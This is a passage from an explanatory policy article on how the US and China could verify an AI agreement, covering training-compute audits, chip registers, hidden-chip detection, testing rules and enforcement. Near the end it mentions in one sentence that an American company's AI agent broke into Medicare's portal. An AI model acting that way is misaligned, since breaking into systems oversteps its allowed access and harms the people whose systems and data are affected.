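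**Power meters and other sensors.** A meter shows roughly how hard a data centre is working. The owner declares what the work was, and the inspector repeats part of it to see whether the declaration is true. In one method, the developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training and hands over a fingerprint of each, a short code that changes if the copy changes. The inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one copy to the next, and compares fingerprints. If 1% of the entries are false and the inspector repeats 300, the chance of missing every false one is

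0.99^300 ≈ 5%.

Even this sample takes a lot of computing. If the run had 10,000 intervals, repeating 300 of them would take 3% of the original computing. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 87 days on 1,000 H100s. The machines would have to be in a data centre that both governments trusted with the developer's code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Chips can also produce slightly different answers when they repeat the same calculation, so the inspector needs a way to tell these differences from a false entry.

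The accounts must also be nearly complete. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.9 million chip-days. The largest data centre known in mid-2026 had the power of about 700,000 H100s, which comes to 256 million chip-days a year. Its inspectors would have to explain

1 − 2.9 ÷ 256 ≈ 99%

of its work before they could rule out a secret run of that size. A power meter with an error of 2% could not do that. Ansari's 2026 review of hardware-level governance is also discouraging about instruments on their own, since software that recognises AI training has had good results only where the operator cooperated.

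Staff could report violations confidentially to the other party or to an international body, under an agreement that protected and perhaps rewarded whistleblowers. If 200 people knew of a secret training run and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. With ten people it would be about 10%. A government that chose its staff for loyalty and watched their families could make a report much less likely. A project that used AI agents for most of its engineering would need fewer people, so fewer could report it.

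**Interviews.** Inspectors would question engineers and managers separately and look for contradictions. UN inspectors learned a lot this way in Iraq. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

**National intelligence.** Each country would keep using its own spies, satellites and intercepted messages, as it does now. A country needs no one's permission to do this, but it often can't show its evidence to a third country without exposing a source.

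| Method | How ready it is | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Makers have sales records; no complete count of existing chips | National capacity; the locations of data centres |
| Data-centre inspection | Ready where the host agrees | Building layout, suppliers, possible targets for an attack |
| Security features in the chip | Basic versions in use; not proven against a state | Weights and code, if the protection fails |
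| Network taps | Need more development and testing | Data in transit, including parts of the model |
| Sensors and repeated work | Meters exist; the analysis does not yet work reliably | Code and training data given to the trusted data centre |
| Whistleblowers | Ready soon | Whatever the person knows, including legitimate secrets |
| Interviews | Ready soon | Methods and plans that staff let slip |
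| National intelligence | In use | Potentially anything |

Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent, so a cheat who defeats one must still defeat the rest. The technical layers do seem independent of the human ones. The human layers seem less independent of each other, because a police state that can silence a whistleblower can also coach the people whom inspectors interview. The technical methods matter most in such a state, but Baker and colleagues expect them to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.

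### Looking for 10,000 hidden chips

Suppose a government keeps 10,000 H100s off the register and runs them in secret for a year. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they perform

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is enough to exceed the threshold in California's and New York's laws. The cluster would draw about 13 megawatts before cooling, as many factories do. It would exceed the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in less than three days, pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 after 29 days, and reach 10^26 after 289 days.

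To stop a run of 10^26 FLOP, the other government must find the cluster and act within about nine and a half months. Imperfect searches might be enough. If investigators searched thoroughly every three months, with an even chance of finding the cluster each time, they would get three attempts before the run finished. The chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.5^3, or 88%.

Better training methods shorten the deadline. This table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to train a model as capable as one that needs 10^26 FLOP today, assuming that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year.

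| Start of the run | Compute needed | 10,000 hidden chips | 1,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 FLOP | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 48 days | 1.3 years |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 8 days | 80 days |
| In three years | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.3 days | 13 days |

In two years, a quarterly search would usually find the 10,000 chips only after they had finished. By then, 1,000 chips, which fit in an ordinary warehouse, could do in under three months what 10,000 take most of a year to do now.

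The table may be too pessimistic, because an agreement that slowed research at the leading companies would also slow improvements in training methods. It is also too optimistic, because it counts only the time to find the chips. A government also has to be convinced by the evidence and then decide what to do.

Investigators should therefore look for missing chips rather than wait for a training run to begin. They have a better chance of noticing the chips' disappearance, which happens earlier because the cheat has to collect the chips, move them and connect them to a power supply. Inspectors who checked a register of chips every month could discover the loss before training began. But this would work only for registered chips, and China may have obtained 140,000 chips by diversion in 2024 alone. An agreement would have to begin with an amnesty or some other way of getting those chips declared.

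### Rules that no meter can check

These methods are best suited to verifying a cap on training compute, because computing uses chips, power and time, and inspectors can measure all three. The governments would still have to agree on what to count. For example, if one model is used to train another, they would have to decide whether the compute used to train the first counts towards the second model's total.

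A rule on testing is harder to verify. Scher and Thiergart separate three problems: confirming that the tested model is the real one, protecting each side's secrets during the test, and making sure the test is any good. Confidential computing could help with the first two. The American tester would supply the questions, the Chinese developer would supply the model, and both would approve the program that ran the model on the questions. The program would report a score and a fingerprint of the weights without showing either side the other's material. An inspector could later check that the model on sale had the same fingerprint. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of this soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a determined state.

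Computing hardware cannot solve the third problem. A model may fail to give instructions for a weapon because it lacks the information or because the tester's prompts were poor. It may also do much better six months later, when someone connects it to better tools. If the rule requires developers to test a model "adequately", two governments that distrust each other could argue indefinitely about what that means. They would do better to agree on a named set of tests, run by people both sides accept, and to revise it often.

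Hardware checks are also of little use for verifying that companies report incidents honestly. A company that conceals a breach still has all its registered chips, and its data centre uses about the same power as usual. The victim may notice the breach, or an employee may report it. This is a serious weakness because an incident channel is one of the few things Washington and Beijing have agreed on.

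The six layers do not cover the promise about military decisions. Baker and colleagues designed them for work that uses thousands of chips for months, but a drone's targeting software runs on a single small processor.

### After a breach

Both studies focus more on finding violations than on what should follow. But Baker and colleagues point out that a state that turns inspectors away may be hiding a violation or protecting a legitimate secret, and that the inspectors cannot tell which. The agreement could make the refusal itself a breach, so that governments could respond without proving what was in the building.

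In a bilateral deal, the simplest penalty for a violation is that the other side stops complying too. If China exceeded a cap on training, American companies could exceed it as well. This deters a country that values its rival's restraint, and it requires no court. But a single violation, or even a false alarm, could end the agreement. The history of arms control also suggests that governments respond slowly. The United States formally accused Russia of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2014 and withdrew from it in 2019. In the same five years, 10,000 hidden chips could complete six training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

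Withholding chips, as in the certification schemes of Belfield and of Trager and colleagues, is a more targeted response. But it would work on China only while China needed foreign chips, and China has nothing comparable to withhold from the United States, except perhaps rare earths. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft goes much further and would allow measures from sanctions to sabotage and military force against a project that threatens to produce superintelligence. As in Iran, the threat of attack would make a government slower to tell inspectors where its sites are.

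Chipmakers could also design chips that stop working when their owner breaks the rules, but neither country would accept chips that the other could disable on its own. Baker and colleagues are cautious about tools that both verify compliance and punish violations, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

### Is a deal worth seeking?

Scher and Thiergart, the more hopeful of the two groups of researchers, think governments could verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice if they wanted to badly enough, because physical access can replace technology that is not ready. For example, a government that can't trust a remote signal from a data centre can station an inspector there. But most of the methods they describe still needed years of research, and no American or Chinese official has publicly proposed letting the other country's inspectors into a frontier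 laboratory.

Baker and colleagues see a possible bargain in which China admits monitors in return for more American chips. If the United States could verify what a buyer does with its chips, it could sell more of them with less risk, and American companies would earn more. Washington would have to be willing to negotiate over chips, which it declined to do in September. The offer would also appeal to China only for a limited time. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies were placing few orders for the H200 as they tried to build their own chips, though he thought they were many years behind.

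Others think a detailed agreement would be premature. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, note that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement and argue that the two governments need to talk regularly. The experts cited in Lim and Kok (2026), *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, but also deep mistrust, worsened by accusations of AI theft. Starting small has worked before, when Moscow and Washington set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed a treaty limiting nuclear missiles. But nine years is a long time in AI, and if training keeps getting cheaper, a cap on it will be harder to verify each year the governments wait.

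The White House objects to the aim itself. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed dialogue in September but said that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Trump has said that slowing AI development would help China catch up. Bessent thinks a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. He is partly right, since better models can help defenders find and repair weaknesses. But a lead over China does not protect against American models, and an American company's agent broke into Medicare's portal.

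Scher and Thiergart concede that the United States may not need an agreement if export controls and very strong security around model weights keep frontier development in America, where domestic law can regulate it, though they add that this might hold only in the short term. The argument is reasonable, but it looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2024, because Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average and Huawei's output is growing.

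Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose trade secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. Any government that wanted to spy on its rivals or its own citizens would be tempted to exploit an international body that could see every large computation in the world. That is a reason to monitor only very large users of computing, though that limit will become harder to keep as training gets cheaper.

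Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could agree on what counts as an incident and which offices will answer the line, even if these arguments remain unsettled. The two countries could also each choose one data centre that does no secret work, install the same taps and meters, and invite the other's engineers to try to fool the equipment. Baker and colleagues recommend pilots and adversarial tests of this kind, and neither government would have to limit its AI development to run such a test.
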